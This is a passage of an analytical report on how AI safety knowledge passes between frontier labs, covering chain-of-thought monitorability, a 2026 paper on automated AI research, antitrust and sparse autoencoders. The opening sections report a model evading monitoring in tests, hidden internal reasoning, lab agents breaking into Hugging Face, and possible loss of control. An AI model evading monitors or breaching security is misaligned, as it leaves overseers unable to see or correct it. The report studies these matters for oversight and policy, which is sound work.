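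Astra was a harder test, because preserving monitorability might have meant delaying or changing a major product. OpenAI released the model. In its safety overview, the company called preserving monitorability a core research goal but noted that the worrying results came largely from tests in which researchers told Astra to evade monitoring. In other tests, Astra was less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to break security and safety restrictions. The joint paper had recommended basing such decisions on all the risks together, so releasing Astra did not contradict anything OpenAI employees had signed.

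People on both sides of the debate over Astra had signed the paper. Constantin reports that Pachocki warned against a race toward models that can't be monitored, although his own company, OpenAI, had just released Astra. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, another signatory, was among those worried about Astra. News reports suggested that its architecture let it do more reasoning internally, but OpenAI had not clearly confirmed this. A week after the release, Greenblatt and two colleagues proposed that labs report how much reasoning their architectures allow without readable steps, and have outsiders verify it.

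Shah and Anca Dragan of Google DeepMind, who had also signed the joint paper, went further than it did that month. According to Davies and Bearman, they wanted developers to preserve transparent architectures, through their own commitments or possibly regulation, and to show that any move away from written reasoning does not make a model harder to monitor. They may well believe this is necessary for safety, but such a rule would also benefit Google DeepMind if a rival depended more on the new architectures.

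Davies and Bearman describe the underlying problem as coordination. Most labs seem to value monitorability, but each may hesitate to make sacrifices for it unless its competitors do the same. They hoped that disclosure would provide some assurance, but concluded from Astra's release that pressure on a lab's reputation may not be enough.

### What passed between the labs

The labs came to share an agenda and much of their vocabulary, and they borrowed some test designs, but they did not adopt a common measure.

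The term "monitorability" was in use before the joint paper. Emmons and colleagues credit OpenAI's March 2025 study with arguing that researchers should focus on monitorability instead of faithfulness, which is whether the text reflects the model's real internal process. Google DeepMind thus took up a rival's term, and the joint paper probably helped to spread it. But definitions differ, so a model could do well by one and badly by another. OpenAI defines monitorability as a monitor's ability to predict facts about a model's behaviour. Google DeepMind's scores measure whether a person can follow the reasoning. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines it more broadly to cover everything an overseer can learn from a system's actions, outputs and other evidence.

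The clearest case of a borrowed test design is OpenAI's intervention tests, for which OpenAI named Anthropic's spring 2025 study as one of the inspirations. Google DeepMind's comparison of monitors that see actions, reasoning or both closely resembles one that OpenAI had reported seven months earlier. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* introduced tests of how well models control their reasoning text, and by October Anthropic and Google DeepMind were reporting on the same ability. They may have followed OpenAI or responded separately to the same concern. OpenAI's and Anthropic's designs were all public, so a lab with no author on the joint paper could also have used them.

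Ready-made tools spread less. Google DeepMind published its prompt and OpenAI published its test data, but a year after the prompt came out, Davies and Bearman credited only Google DeepMind, of the three labs, with reporting legibility in that form. The best example of a shared tool is LinuxArena, a simulated software environment that both Anthropic and Google DeepMind used. Shlegeris was one of its many authors. As with ARC Evals in 2023, people outside the frontier labs helped supply what the labs shared.

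The joint paper's effect is difficult to isolate because many of its authors also did the follow-up work. Emmons and Shah built Google DeepMind's scores, and Baker and Pachocki worked on OpenAI's tests. They had been studying the subject before they signed the paper, and might have done the same work without it. The paper's effect can't be determined from Davies and Bearman's audit, since all three labs in it had authors on the paper. A better comparison would include developers with no authors on it.

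Researchers may also have told each other useful things while drafting. The other authors probably knew about Google DeepMind's study of when models struggle to evade monitors before it came out, but that gave their labs a lead of weeks at most.

AISI comes closest to providing a common measure, because it applies the same tests to models from different labs before release. In December 2026, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties that make models monitorable were weakening, some faster than they had expected. Joseph Bloom, who co-wrote it, had also signed the joint paper. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported in *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026) that Astra, without writing out any working, solved maths problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The hardest problems earlier models had solved this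 way would take such a student about six minutes.

The labs themselves still had no such common measure. In *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, draganover (2026) called on all frontier labs on 5 December to publish how their models' ability to work without written reasoning changes as the models get better at predicting text, which only OpenAI had done.

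## The 2026 paper on automated AI research

In September 2026, the next prominent cross-lab paper, *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026), warned that AI systems able to do AI research and development (R&D) could compress years of progress into months or less. It called on governments to act, whereas the 2025 paper had called on AI developers to change what they measured and published.

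The Cambridge Programme on AI Science & Policy, at the University of Cambridge, published the paper on 28 September. Its lead author is Alan Chan of GovAI, and Christoph Winter is the second of its 22 authors. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, signed both this paper and the 2025 one, and Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, signed both this paper and the 2023 one. Anton Korinek of Anthropic and Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, also signed, as did the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, but nobody from Google DeepMind did. The paper lists Dawn Song under the University of California, Berkeley, but Stan (2026), in *The window for action may close*, notes that she is also Meta's vice president of AI research.

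The 2026 paper has one OpenAI author and two from Anthropic, so two of its 231 author pairs are cross-lab. That is less than 1%, compared with 18% on the 2025 paper. Counting Microsoft and Meta as frontier labs would raise the number of cross-lab pairs to nine. The paper drew attention because its few lab authors were so senior.

### From automated research to an intelligence explosion

Only a few thousand people now do frontier AI research. If an AI system could do their work, a company could run many copies of it. To estimate how many, Chan and colleagues started with the about 10 trillion tokens of text that OpenAI's computers could generate in a day. They divided this by the roughly 500,000 tokens that a model writes on a task that takes a researcher a working day. The result is equivalent to 20 million researchers, with a range of 2 million to 200 million.

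These automated researchers would improve the software they run on, which would make them more numerous or more capable. The paper models this loop with an equation from the economics of innovation:

dA/dt = A^(1 − δ) × E^λ

Here A is the quality of AI software and E is the amount of research labour. A larger λ means that extra labour adds more to progress, and a larger δ means that new ideas get harder to find as the software improves. If AI does all the research, E grows in proportion to A, so the growth rate of A is proportional to A^(λ − δ). Progress speeds up if λ > δ and slows down if λ < δ.

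Chan and colleagues used averages of published estimates, 1.40 for λ and 1.01 for δ. With those values, each doubling of software quality takes 76% as long as the one before. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, progress is more than ten times as fast as today after about 17 months.

The estimates are very uncertain. They come from three sub-fields, and in two of them the 90% credible interval for λ/δ includes values below 1. If λ were 0.90, for example, each doubling would take 8% longer than the last. According to the paper, some gains credited to better software may have depended on growing computing power, and the number of published researchers is a crude measure of labour. Economists have also tested such models only on growth of a few percent a year. *AI pioneers warn of an "intelligence explosion"* (Olson, 2026) reports that the paper's authors consider an explosion far from certain.

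If it did happen, they expect large benefits, such as earlier medical cures, but also three dangers: AI could change faster than society can adapt, people could lose control of it, and whoever led the race could escape the usual checks on power. Their requests to policymakers fall into three groups:

- Visibility: require frontier companies to report how much of their research AI does and how fast it is progressing, and place auditors inside them.
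- Steering and constraint: set safety conditions for further development, consider limits on how much capabilities can grow in a given period, prepare ways to pause specific research in data centres, and develop tools to verify international agreements.
- Adaptation: write emergency plans, strengthen defences against biological and cyber attacks, and make sure that governments' own use of AI stays within the law.

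They also warned that badly designed powers could let a government slow every company except its favourite.

### What the labs disclosed, and where

The paper's figures about the labs were already public. The most striking is that the share of Anthropic's R&D work done by AI with only high-level human supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. It comes from Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which the company had released by 17 September, when Wheatley (2026) covered it in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*. The paper also reports that AI's share of approved code at Anthropic rose from low single digits to over 80% between January 2025 and May 2026, a figure that apparently comes from a June essay Clark co-wrote. Chan and colleagues cited a post OpenAI published in the same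 month as their paper for the company's progress on research tasks that would take its staff days.

The calculations in the supplement are new, but their inputs come from published work. The estimate of the AI workforce uses a method Denain, Ho and Sevilla published in 2025. OpenAI's chief scientist was an author and presumably knew how much text his company could generate, but the paper gives only a round number for this. OpenAI and Anthropic probably also have better records than anyone of how much labour and computing power went into each improvement. They could have narrowed the wide intervals for λ/δ with these records, but the paper uses estimates based on counts of published authors.

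Labs had more informative evidence than this. METR, formerly ARC Evals, had access to internal information when it studied how much AI was accelerating research at Anthropic. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR's evaluators found most informative. The company's stated aim was to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". This fits what the economic models predict for rivals with separate research budgets.

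The labs did share some data that autumn, though not through a joint paper. In November, Pachocki published how OpenAI's pretraining loss had changed since GPT-3.5. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text before any reinforcement learning, so a lower loss means a stronger base model. On 4 December, Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), "responded in kind" with Anthropic's curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He wrote that labs rarely share such data. Each company can now compare its progress with its rival's, which neither could have done from the September paper.

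### What signing cost

Whether these signatures were a credible signal depends on what each party risked. The judgements in the table are rough because none of the parties published its reasons for taking part.

| Party | Reputation | Legal exposure | Rules on the employer | Staff time | Possible gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (Pachocki) | Draws attention to its own security failures | Raised by a lawsuit over an alleged slowdown | Heavy, if governments adopt them | Probably little | Influence on new rules; a more responsible image |
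| Anthropic (Clark, Korinek) | Critics already call its warnings self-serving | Raised by the same lawsuit | Heavy, if governments adopt them | Probably little | Support for its chief executive's call to slow down |
| Microsoft (Horvitz) | Low | Lower | Depends on who counts as a frontier company | Probably little | A voice in the debate |
| Meta (Song, listed under Berkeley) | Very low | Lower | Depends on who counts as a frontier company | Probably little | Little, as its name is not on the paper |
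| GovAI and university authors | Risk of seeming too close to the labs | Low | None | Probably most of the work | Attention from governments and the press |

The paper hurt OpenAI's reputation. Chan and colleagues, including Pachocki of OpenAI, discussed the incident in which the company's agents broke into Hugging Face. But OpenAI had already published its own reports on the breach, so the paper did not reveal a new failure.

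Support for binding rules looks like the largest commercial risk, since audits and limits on capability growth would delay products and expose secrets. Pachocki and Clark added little to that risk by asking for audits, because both companies had taken similar positions before the paper came out. Yildirim (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google Join Forces for Safety as Antitrust Concerns Mount*, reports that OpenAI was backing the FRONTIER Act, a bill that would make only the top labs submit to independent audits. Anthropic had announced that it would place outside evaluators inside the company, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had just called for the whole industry to slow down. The proposed limits on capability growth went further than the audit bill, so they are a better sign of Pachocki's conviction.

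Staff time was probably the labs' smallest sacrifice, since much of the content resembles earlier work by the paper's non-lab authors. Chan had led a paper on measuring the automation of AI research, and Tom Davidson and Daniel Eth had written one on whether such automation would cause an intelligence explosion. Korinek may have contributed more than the other lab authors, since he and Davidson had published a model of the same feedback loop in July.

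### Signing in a personal capacity

According to Stan, the authors wrote in a personal capacity, as the 2025 paper's authors had. An executive who signs as an individual has less reason to repeat an agreed company position than one who speaks for the company, so the signature is better evidence of what the signatory believes. It is weaker evidence of what the company will do, because the company can later ignore the paper without breaking a promise.

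An executive's individual signature is weaker evidence of a lab's intentions than a binding public promise from the lab. Suppose, hypothetically, that half of all frontier labs would truly accept outside limits on their research. If 60% of these labs and 10% of the others would make a binding public promise, such a promise raises the chance that a lab would accept limits from 50% to 86%. Letting an executive sign as an individual is much easier. If 90% of the labs that would accept limits and 70% of the others would allow it, a signature raises the chance from 50% to only 56%.

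Olson's report on the day of publication described the authors as researchers and policy leaders "including at OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft". Readers who remember the employers but not the disclaimer may give the companies credit and think they endorsed the requests.

Senior staff also can't fully separate themselves from their employers. Pachocki leads the research that governments would constrain under the paper's proposals, and Clark helped found his company. Both firms at least tolerated the publication, which suggests they did not consider the proposals a serious threat, perhaps because they agreed with them or expected governments to ignore them.

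### The case for cheap talk

The labs revealed nothing new in the paper and made no commitments. Its recommendations are for policymakers, and often only suggest things to "consider". None sets OpenAI or Anthropic a task that outsiders could check. The 2025 paper was more demanding in this respect, because outsiders could check whether each lab had published monitorability results.

The request for transparency was also popular among researchers. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, interviewed 25 AI researchers and found that nearly all favoured transparency measures but disagreed about red lines. A researcher who agrees with most colleagues risks little by signing. The requests for constraints were more controversial, but they had little chance of becoming law soon. Two weeks before publication, the Senate majority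 leader, John Thune, had said that passing anything on AI would be difficult in the near term, and President Trump opposed restrictions.

Some critics go further and argue that the labs would profit from the rules. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), an American competition regulator, said that companies asking for both regulation and an antitrust exemption wanted barriers against new competitors. Aidan Gomez, who runs the smaller AI company Cohere, called the large labs' proposals "a cartel by another name". Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, called the request for an exemption a ruse. These critics were attacking the companies' lobbying, and Ferguson and Gomez spoke before the paper appeared. Gomez also has a commercial interest in weakening larger rivals. If the critics are right, however, even a company that did not care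 about safety would have benefited from signing.

### The case that senior signatures matter

Pachocki and Clark can influence what their companies do, and they are now on record as supporting government limits. If OpenAI or Anthropic later opposes a law that sets such limits, legislators and the company's own employees can quote them, which would embarrass the company more than quoting a junior researcher would.

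They also signed alongside people who openly distrust the labs. The day after publication, Chan told reporters in Washington that "we can't trust them completely" to report on the safety of their models. Gioino (2026), in *'We can't trust them completely'*, reports that Chan and his co-author Sam Manning spent most of the briefing on what they thought was already going wrong, including labs running their strongest models internally with safeguards off. A company that only wanted good publicity would probably have chosen other partners.

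In 1982 the economists Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel showed that cheap talk, meaning statements that carry no direct penalty or reward for the sender, can convey information if the sender and the receiver want partly the same thing. Governments can't see most of what happens inside the labs, but both sides want to avoid a disaster, so the labs' statements can inform officials. When senior people at two rival companies say that AI is taking over AI research, officials have more reason to investigate than if one company says it alone. But both companies also benefit when customers and investors believe their models are extremely capable, so their agreement isn't independent confirmation.

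Officials would also have to interpret the figures correctly. Narayanan, a computer scientist who writes about exaggerated claims for AI, welcomed Anthropic's openness but thought its chart did not imply an approaching intelligence explosion. The highest level of automation in the chart was still 0%. He expects people to remain a bottleneck because the work between well-defined tasks is hard to hand over to AI.

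Events since September do not show whether the signatures changed anything. Anthropic and OpenAI both slowed some of their work in November, but Amodei had called for a slowdown before the paper, and OpenAI had paused training for the second time in three months only days before it. Pachocki later proposed limits based on pretraining loss, which are close to the limits on capability growth requested in the paper. He had already been thinking about the subject, so his signature and his proposal may both reflect the same concern. The paper is evidence of what a few influential people believed, but it is much weaker evidence of what their companies would give up and almost no evidence of knowledge passing between them.

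### Cooperation disclosed at a briefing

The labs had been in contact before the paper came out. The public learned of this from a press briefing in Washington on 15 September, where Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global policy, said the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind on safety. The work had been going on for several weeks, according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026).

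A count of joint papers would miss Google DeepMind's link with its two rivals, because the September paper has no author from the company, although all three were working together at the time. The contact Lehane described could have involved much more practical knowledge than the paper did, but he gave few details. The reports on his briefing do not identify the researchers involved or any method that one lab took from another.

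Lehane's statement is partly a signal, since he was in Washington to meet lawmakers and a story about rivals cooperating on safety could help OpenAI there. Still, the statement was riskier than a general claim to care about safety, because Anthropic or Google could have contradicted it.

Other cooperation between labs has also produced no joint paper. Felstead's *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) describes how OpenAI and Anthropic each ran its own safety tests on the other's public models in 2025. The companies published their findings separately. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include all three frontier labs, announced an information-sharing agreement in March 2025 but has disclosed very little about how the agreement works.

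### How antitrust worries affect the written record

Antitrust law gives rivals a reason to be careful about what they write together. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust statute, prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts usually weigh an agreement's benefits against its harms but condemn some kinds outright, including most agreements to fix prices or restrict output. A joint decision to delay new models could count as restricting output even if its purpose is safety.

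Since the offence requires an agreement, the legal risk depends on how the labs arrange a pause. Felstead compares four versions:

- Each lab decides for itself to pause. This raises little concern.
- The labs sign a contract to pause if a model fails a safety test. This carries a considerable risk.
- Each lab makes its own contract with the same auditor and promises to pause if anyone's model fails. A court could still treat this as a joint restriction, although the auditor's independence might help the labs.
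- A law requires the pause. Complying with it does not violate antitrust law.

Sharing information can also raise antitrust concerns, because exchanging release dates or pricing plans may help rivals coordinate without a formal agreement. Access to an unreleased model may reveal such plans. Felstead thinks most joint safety testing and incident sharing would probably survive a legal challenge, but labs may still avoid them because lawsuits are expensive and the rules are unclear. The FTC and the Department of Justice withdrew their guidelines on collaboration between competitors in December 2024.

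The risk became more concrete a week before the paper. Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) reports on a suit alleging that the four companies coordinated to slow AI development, which may have harmed paying subscribers. OpenAI's Sam Altman and SpaceXAI's Elon Musk had recently publicly supported Amodei's call for a slowdown. Whatever its merits, the suit gives company lawyers a reason to check any document that rivals sign together.

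A policy paper is among the safest things they can sign. American courts generally protect competitors' joint appeals to the government, and personal authorship makes it harder to present a paper as an agreement between companies. Pachocki's November proposal also fits the legal constraints. As Kaplan describes it, each lab would adopt the "common limits" individually, promising not to cross a limit until it could understand and monitor its models well enough. This resembles Felstead's first version, although a court might see an agreement if the labs had negotiated the limits in private.

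If lawyers remove sensitive details and joint promises, published papers will make cooperation look more general and less practical than it is. But antitrust law could also encourage labs to record more. Under the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, partners that notify the government of a research venture can limit their potential damages to the actual harm, rather than triple that amount. The main protection covers people making or performing a contract, which favours formal projects over informal contact.

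The companies disagreed about how much the law restricted them. Amodei wanted the government to mediate or issue waivers, while Lehane did not expect to need a waiver and pointed out that airlines already share safety information. Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, also argues that labs have more room for joint safety work than the debate over a waiver suggests. A Senate bill would exempt the sharing of data on biological threats, cyberattacks and Chinese espionage, according to Kitson (2026), in *OpenAI, Google and Anthropic agree to collaborate on AI safety*. It would apparently not cover an agreement to slow down. AI companies asked Congress and regulators for a broader exemption that would cover such an agreement, but the Trump administration dismissed the request as "moat-digging", according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*.

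Antitrust worries are therefore a good explanation for why labs have not jointly promised to pause, but a weaker one for why they have not shared technical data. Anthropic redacted METR's report to keep other developers from catching up, and did not cite competition law.

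## Sparse autoencoders, a method that spread without joint papers

A sparse autoencoder is a small neural network that researchers use to find out what a larger one represents internally. The method belongs to interpretability, the part of AI safety research that studies the inner workings of models. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI all published major work on it between October 2023 and June 2024. The labs built on each other's results, but none of the main papers from those months had authors from more than one of them.

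### Turning a model's activity into features

When a language model processes a token, each of its neurons takes a numerical value. Interpreting these values one neuron at a time rarely works, because many neurons respond to unrelated things. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023) describes a neuron in a small model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. The likely cause is superposition, in which a model represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept its own combination of neurons. This works as long as only a few concepts are active at once.

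A sparse autoencoder tries to recover those concepts in two steps. Its encoder turns the neuron values into strengths for a much larger set of features and sets negative strengths to zero. Its decoder then multiplies each feature's strength by that feature's pattern of neuron values and adds up the results, which should reproduce the original values. Training minimises this loss:

L = Σ(x_i − x̂_i)² + λ Σ f_j

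Here x_i is the value of neuron i, x̂_i is its reconstructed value, and f_j is the strength of feature j. The first term penalises reconstruction errors. The second penalises the use of features, so most strengths end up at zero, and a larger λ increases this penalty. Researchers then look at the texts that activate a feature and try to give it a name, such as "Arabic script".

Suppose two neurons have the values 3 and 4, and the autoencoder has three features with the patterns (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The first two features reproduce the values exactly with strengths of 3 and 4. The third also reproduces them exactly, on its own, with a strength of 5. If λ = 1, the loss is 7 with two features and 5 with one, so training favours the single feature.

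But the loss is even lower if the third feature has a strength of only 4.5. The reconstructed values are then 2.7 and 3.6, and the loss is 0.25 + 4.5 = 4.75. The penalty therefore makes the autoencoder underestimate how active its features are, a problem called shrinkage. Much of the labs' work in 2024 went into fixing it.

### Two papers in the autumn of 2023

Researchers had been breaking images down into a few active patterns since the 1990s. The use of this approach on superposition in language models grew out of an exchange between Anthropic and people outside the frontier labs. In 2022 Anthropic published a study of superposition in toy models and suggested this family of methods as one possible remedy. Lee Sharkey and two colleagues soon tried sparse autoencoders on a small language model and posted an interim report.

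In September 2023, Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues turned this work into a full paper, *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*. The researchers, who included Sharkey, listed no frontier lab as an employer. They released their code and scored their features with a method that OpenAI had published earlier that year, in which a language model writes an explanation of a feature and then uses it to predict where the feature will be active. By this measure the features were easier to interpret than single neurons, though the advantage nearly disappeared in the model's last layer.

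In Anthropic's paper, published on 4 October, Bricken and colleagues extracted up to 131,072 features from a model with one layer of 512 neurons. They credited Sharkey's group with focusing on sparse autoencoders while Anthropic was still exploring several approaches. They also thanked Cunningham and some co-authors on the September paper for detailed comments, along with four co-authors of OpenAI's paper on automatic explanations. Some OpenAI staff therefore probably read a rival's paper before publication.

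Anthropic had also shown preliminary results to several outside researchers and asked for comments. One of them, Neel Nanda, repeated the main experiment on a different small model and released two trained autoencoders, a tutorial and some rough training code. Nanda had co-written an Anthropic paper in 2021, and in 2024 he was a senior author of Google DeepMind's papers on the method. Google DeepMind's work was therefore linked to Anthropic through Nanda as well as through the published paper.

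### Three labs improve each other's versions

In 2024 Google DeepMind's interpretability team published its first informal progress update, a format inspired by Anthropic's monthly updates. The update included replications and negative results that the team did not consider ready for a paper.

That April, Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues (2024) addressed shrinkage in *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*. They wrote that their starting point "borrows heavily" from Anthropic's paper, and they also adopted two of its quality measures. In their gated version, one part of the encoder selects which features are active and another estimates how strong they are. The penalty applies only to the first part, so the third feature in the example above could keep its full strength of 5. Gated autoencoders needed about half as many active features as ungated ones to reconstruct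 a model's activity equally well. The conference version, *Improving Sparse Decomposition of Language Model Activations with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, lists all eight authors under Google DeepMind.

OpenAI followed in June with *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024), which used Anthropic's design as its baseline and compared it with Google DeepMind's gated version. Gao and colleagues preferred TopK, a rule that keeps the k strongest features and sets the rest to zero. If the encoder in the example gives the three features strengths of 3, 4 and 5, TopK with k = 1 keeps only the feature with strength 5, which reproduces both neurons exactly. TopK needs no penalty, so it avoids shrinkage. The rule came from a 2013 paper on k-sparse autoencoders, not from a rival lab.

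OpenAI also reduced the number of dead features, which stop activating during training and waste computing power. About 65% of the features were dead in Anthropic's 34-million-feature autoencoder, compared with 7% in OpenAI's largest, which had 16 million features and was trained on GPT-4. One of OpenAI's two remedies resembled an earlier Anthropic technique. Anthropic published the other at about the same time as OpenAI, so the labs may have found it independently.

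When OpenAI replaced GPT-4's internal activity at one layer with the autoencoder's reconstruction, the model predicted text only about as well as one trained with 10% of GPT-4's computing power.

Gao and colleagues thanked Trenton Bricken of Anthropic for comments on a draft. For discussions, they thanked several others at Anthropic, including Chris Olah and Adly Templeton, and Nanda and Vikrant Varma of Google DeepMind. OpenAI is the only employer on the byline, although two authors, Jan Leike and Ilya Sutskever, had left before publication, and Leike went to Anthropic.

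In July, *Jumping Ahead* (Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) presented another Google DeepMind version, JumpReLU. It learns a threshold for each feature and sets any strength below that threshold to zero. With a threshold of 4.5 for every feature in the example, only the strength of 5 would remain nonzero. JumpReLU's penalty counts the active features instead of adding up their strengths, so it causes no shrinkage. Unlike TopK, JumpReLU lets the number of active features vary from token to token.

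JumpReLU reconstructed the model's activity at least as well as TopK, and often slightly better. For the comparison, the Google DeepMind team used OpenAI's remedy for dead features and a revised penalty from Anthropic. They also thanked Tom Conerly, a co-author of Anthropic's 2023 paper, for pointing out errors in an earlier version of their appendix of sample code, so at least one researcher at a rival lab had evidently read it closely.

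In August, Google DeepMind released more than 400 trained autoencoders for Google's Gemma 2 models, with over 30 million features in total (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024, *Gemma Scope*). Training them took more than 20% as much computing power as OpenAI used to train GPT-3. The licence lets anyone use the autoencoders, including competitors, so the release is a spillover in the strict sense.

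The labs were less open about their commercial models. OpenAI released its code and its autoencoders for GPT-2, an old public model, but for GPT-4 it offered only a tool for viewing the features. Lieberum and colleagues noted that outsiders found it hard to build on OpenAI's and Anthropic's largest studies because the models were proprietary.

### How quickly rivals used each idea

By April 2025, a single experiment had combined ideas from all three labs. *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring* (2025) describes an autoencoder trained on OpenAI's GPT-4o using TopK. After training, the researchers replaced TopK with Google DeepMind's JumpReLU to reproduce an Anthropic method for classifying text by its features.

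The table shows how long it took before a rival published work that used or tested each idea.

| Idea | First published by | Used or tested by | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic scoring of explanations | OpenAI, May 2023 | Anthropic, October 2023 | 5 months |
| Anthropic's basic design | Anthropic, October 2023 | Google DeepMind, April 2024 | 6 months |
| Gated autoencoders | Google DeepMind, April 2024 | OpenAI and Anthropic, June 2024 | 2 months |
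| Revised penalty | Anthropic, April 2024 | OpenAI, June 2024; Google DeepMind, July 2024 | 2–3 months |
| TopK for language models | OpenAI, June 2024 | Anthropic, June 2024; Google DeepMind, July 2024 | About a month or less |
| JumpReLU for language models | Google DeepMind, July 2024 | Anthropic, by March 2025 | 8 months or less |

These gaps are upper limits on how long the method took to reach another lab, since a lab has to run its experiments before it can publish them. The method spread between rivals in every direction within months through open publication. None of these studies was a cross-lab paper, so a count of such papers would have missed this spread.

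The acknowledgements add to the evidence from citations by showing that people at different labs talked to each other, but they don't show what those people learned. The comparisons are stronger evidence, because a team has to understand a rival's method to build a working version of it. They also illustrate absorptive capacity. Each lab could test new versions quickly because it already had a team working on the same problem.

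Besides publication, researchers' moves and the conversations noted in the acknowledgements may have sped up the exchange. Hoagy Cunningham, the first author of the September 2023 paper, had joined Anthropic by May 2024 and was soon comparing OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's versions. Callum McDougall co-wrote an Anthropic paper that May and a Google DeepMind report the next year. Such contacts are unlikely to explain all of the exchange, since Google DeepMind tested TopK the month after OpenAI described it publicly.

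Sparse autoencoders mainly changed the labs' research. Anthropic and OpenAI both trained large autoencoders on their commercial models, and Google DeepMind made them for its open models. None of the labs' papers on this work shows that a lab trained or released a model differently because of a rival's autoencoder.

### Negative results and shared tools

Google DeepMind also published negative results. In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues tested whether sparse autoencoders could help detect harmful intent in users' requests, including requests unlike those in the training data. The autoencoders did worse than linear probes, which are simple classifiers trained directly on a model's internal activity. Partly because of this result, the team gave basic research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority.

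A second study that year reached a similar conclusion. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025), by Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues including Nanda and Rajamanoharan, found that on several tasks where sparse autoencoders had first looked promising, simpler methods could match them.

A negative result can be a valuable spillover because a rival that reads it can avoid repeating the failed experiment. It is harder to trace than a new method, since an experiment that nobody runs produces no paper. The Google DeepMind report may have saved other labs a lot of work, but there is no clear sign that it led Anthropic or OpenAI to change their research plans.

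The closest thing to a joint paper appeared in August 2025, almost two years after Anthropic's first paper on sparse autoencoders. *Collaborating on Circuits, New Graph Features, and a Fellowship Opportunity* (Lin, 2025) announced a report by people from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and three smaller organisations, EleutherAI, Goodfire AI and Decode. The report lists 18 authors, including Lindsey and Ameisen, but not each author's employer. Judging by their other papers, at least three worked at Anthropic and two at Google DeepMind, so at least six of the 153 possible pairs of authors link the two labs. None of the 18 is known to have worked at OpenAI at the time.

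The report concerns transcoders, which are similar to sparse autoencoders. A transcoder predicts the output of part of a model from its input, which lets researchers trace how one feature leads to another. Given the words "The state containing Dallas has its capital in", for example, a small Gemma model first activated features for Texas and then features that promote the answer "Austin".

Anthropic had used Google DeepMind's JumpReLU to develop this way of tracing features. Participants in Anthropic's fellowship programme then wrote a free tool, Circuit Tracer, that could run on the transcoders Google DeepMind had released with Gemma Scope. Before their researchers wrote the report together, each lab had already built on the other's published work, so the joint report was more a result of spillovers than a cause of them.

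It did contain new experiments, including some failed ones that could save other teams time. For example, adding a direct connection around the transcoder reduced its errors on GPT-2 but generally did not improve the traced circuits. Lindsey and colleagues also warned that transcoders can break up the geometric structure of a model's representations, so a trace may miss the general method the model uses.

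A count limited to conference papers or preprints would exclude this report, which appeared on Neuronpedia, a website where people can explore models' features. The site announced its first collaboration with Anthropic in June 2025 and new ones with both Anthropic and Google DeepMind in January 2026. A shared platform like this lets rivals use each other's tools without writing anything together.

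Google DeepMind continued to release tools even after it lowered the priority of basic research. Gemma Scope 2 (McDougall et al., 2025) covers the whole Gemma 3 family, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. Outside researchers used it in *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026).

Doubts about the method also grew. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested autoencoders on artificial data with known features, and the autoencoders recovered only 9% of those features. Research has still continued. A critical survey from October, *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026), cites work on search, removing knowledge from models and strengthening their refusals. Three labs invested in sparse autoencoders before anyone had shown that they beat cheaper alternatives on practical tasks, so how fast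 a method spreads is a poor guide to its value for safety.

### Is interpretability unusually open?

Interpretability may be a special case. Features extracted from a small model do little to help a competitor win customers, so a lab loses little by publishing them. In return, outsiders can correct and replicate its work, and its reputation can attract recruits. Researchers in the field also tend to share their work, as with Anthropic's monthly updates and its invitations to outside commentators. Under those conditions, the economic models would predict a high spillover rate with or without joint papers.

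The objection limits how far the sparse autoencoder case generalises. Tests for biological weapons carry security risks that sparse autoencoders do not, and Anthropic removed evidence about the pace of its research from METR's report because it might help competitors. Labs might share that kind of knowledge only under a private agreement.

Public documents were also enough for ideas to spread between labs in areas other than interpretability. Meta adopted RLHF, which had great commercial value, without taking part in the 2017 experiment, and OpenAI credited Anthropic's and Meta's published policies in its own safety framework. All these cases depended on labs continuing to publish, and some labs have since tightened their publication rules.

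## Researchers who change employers

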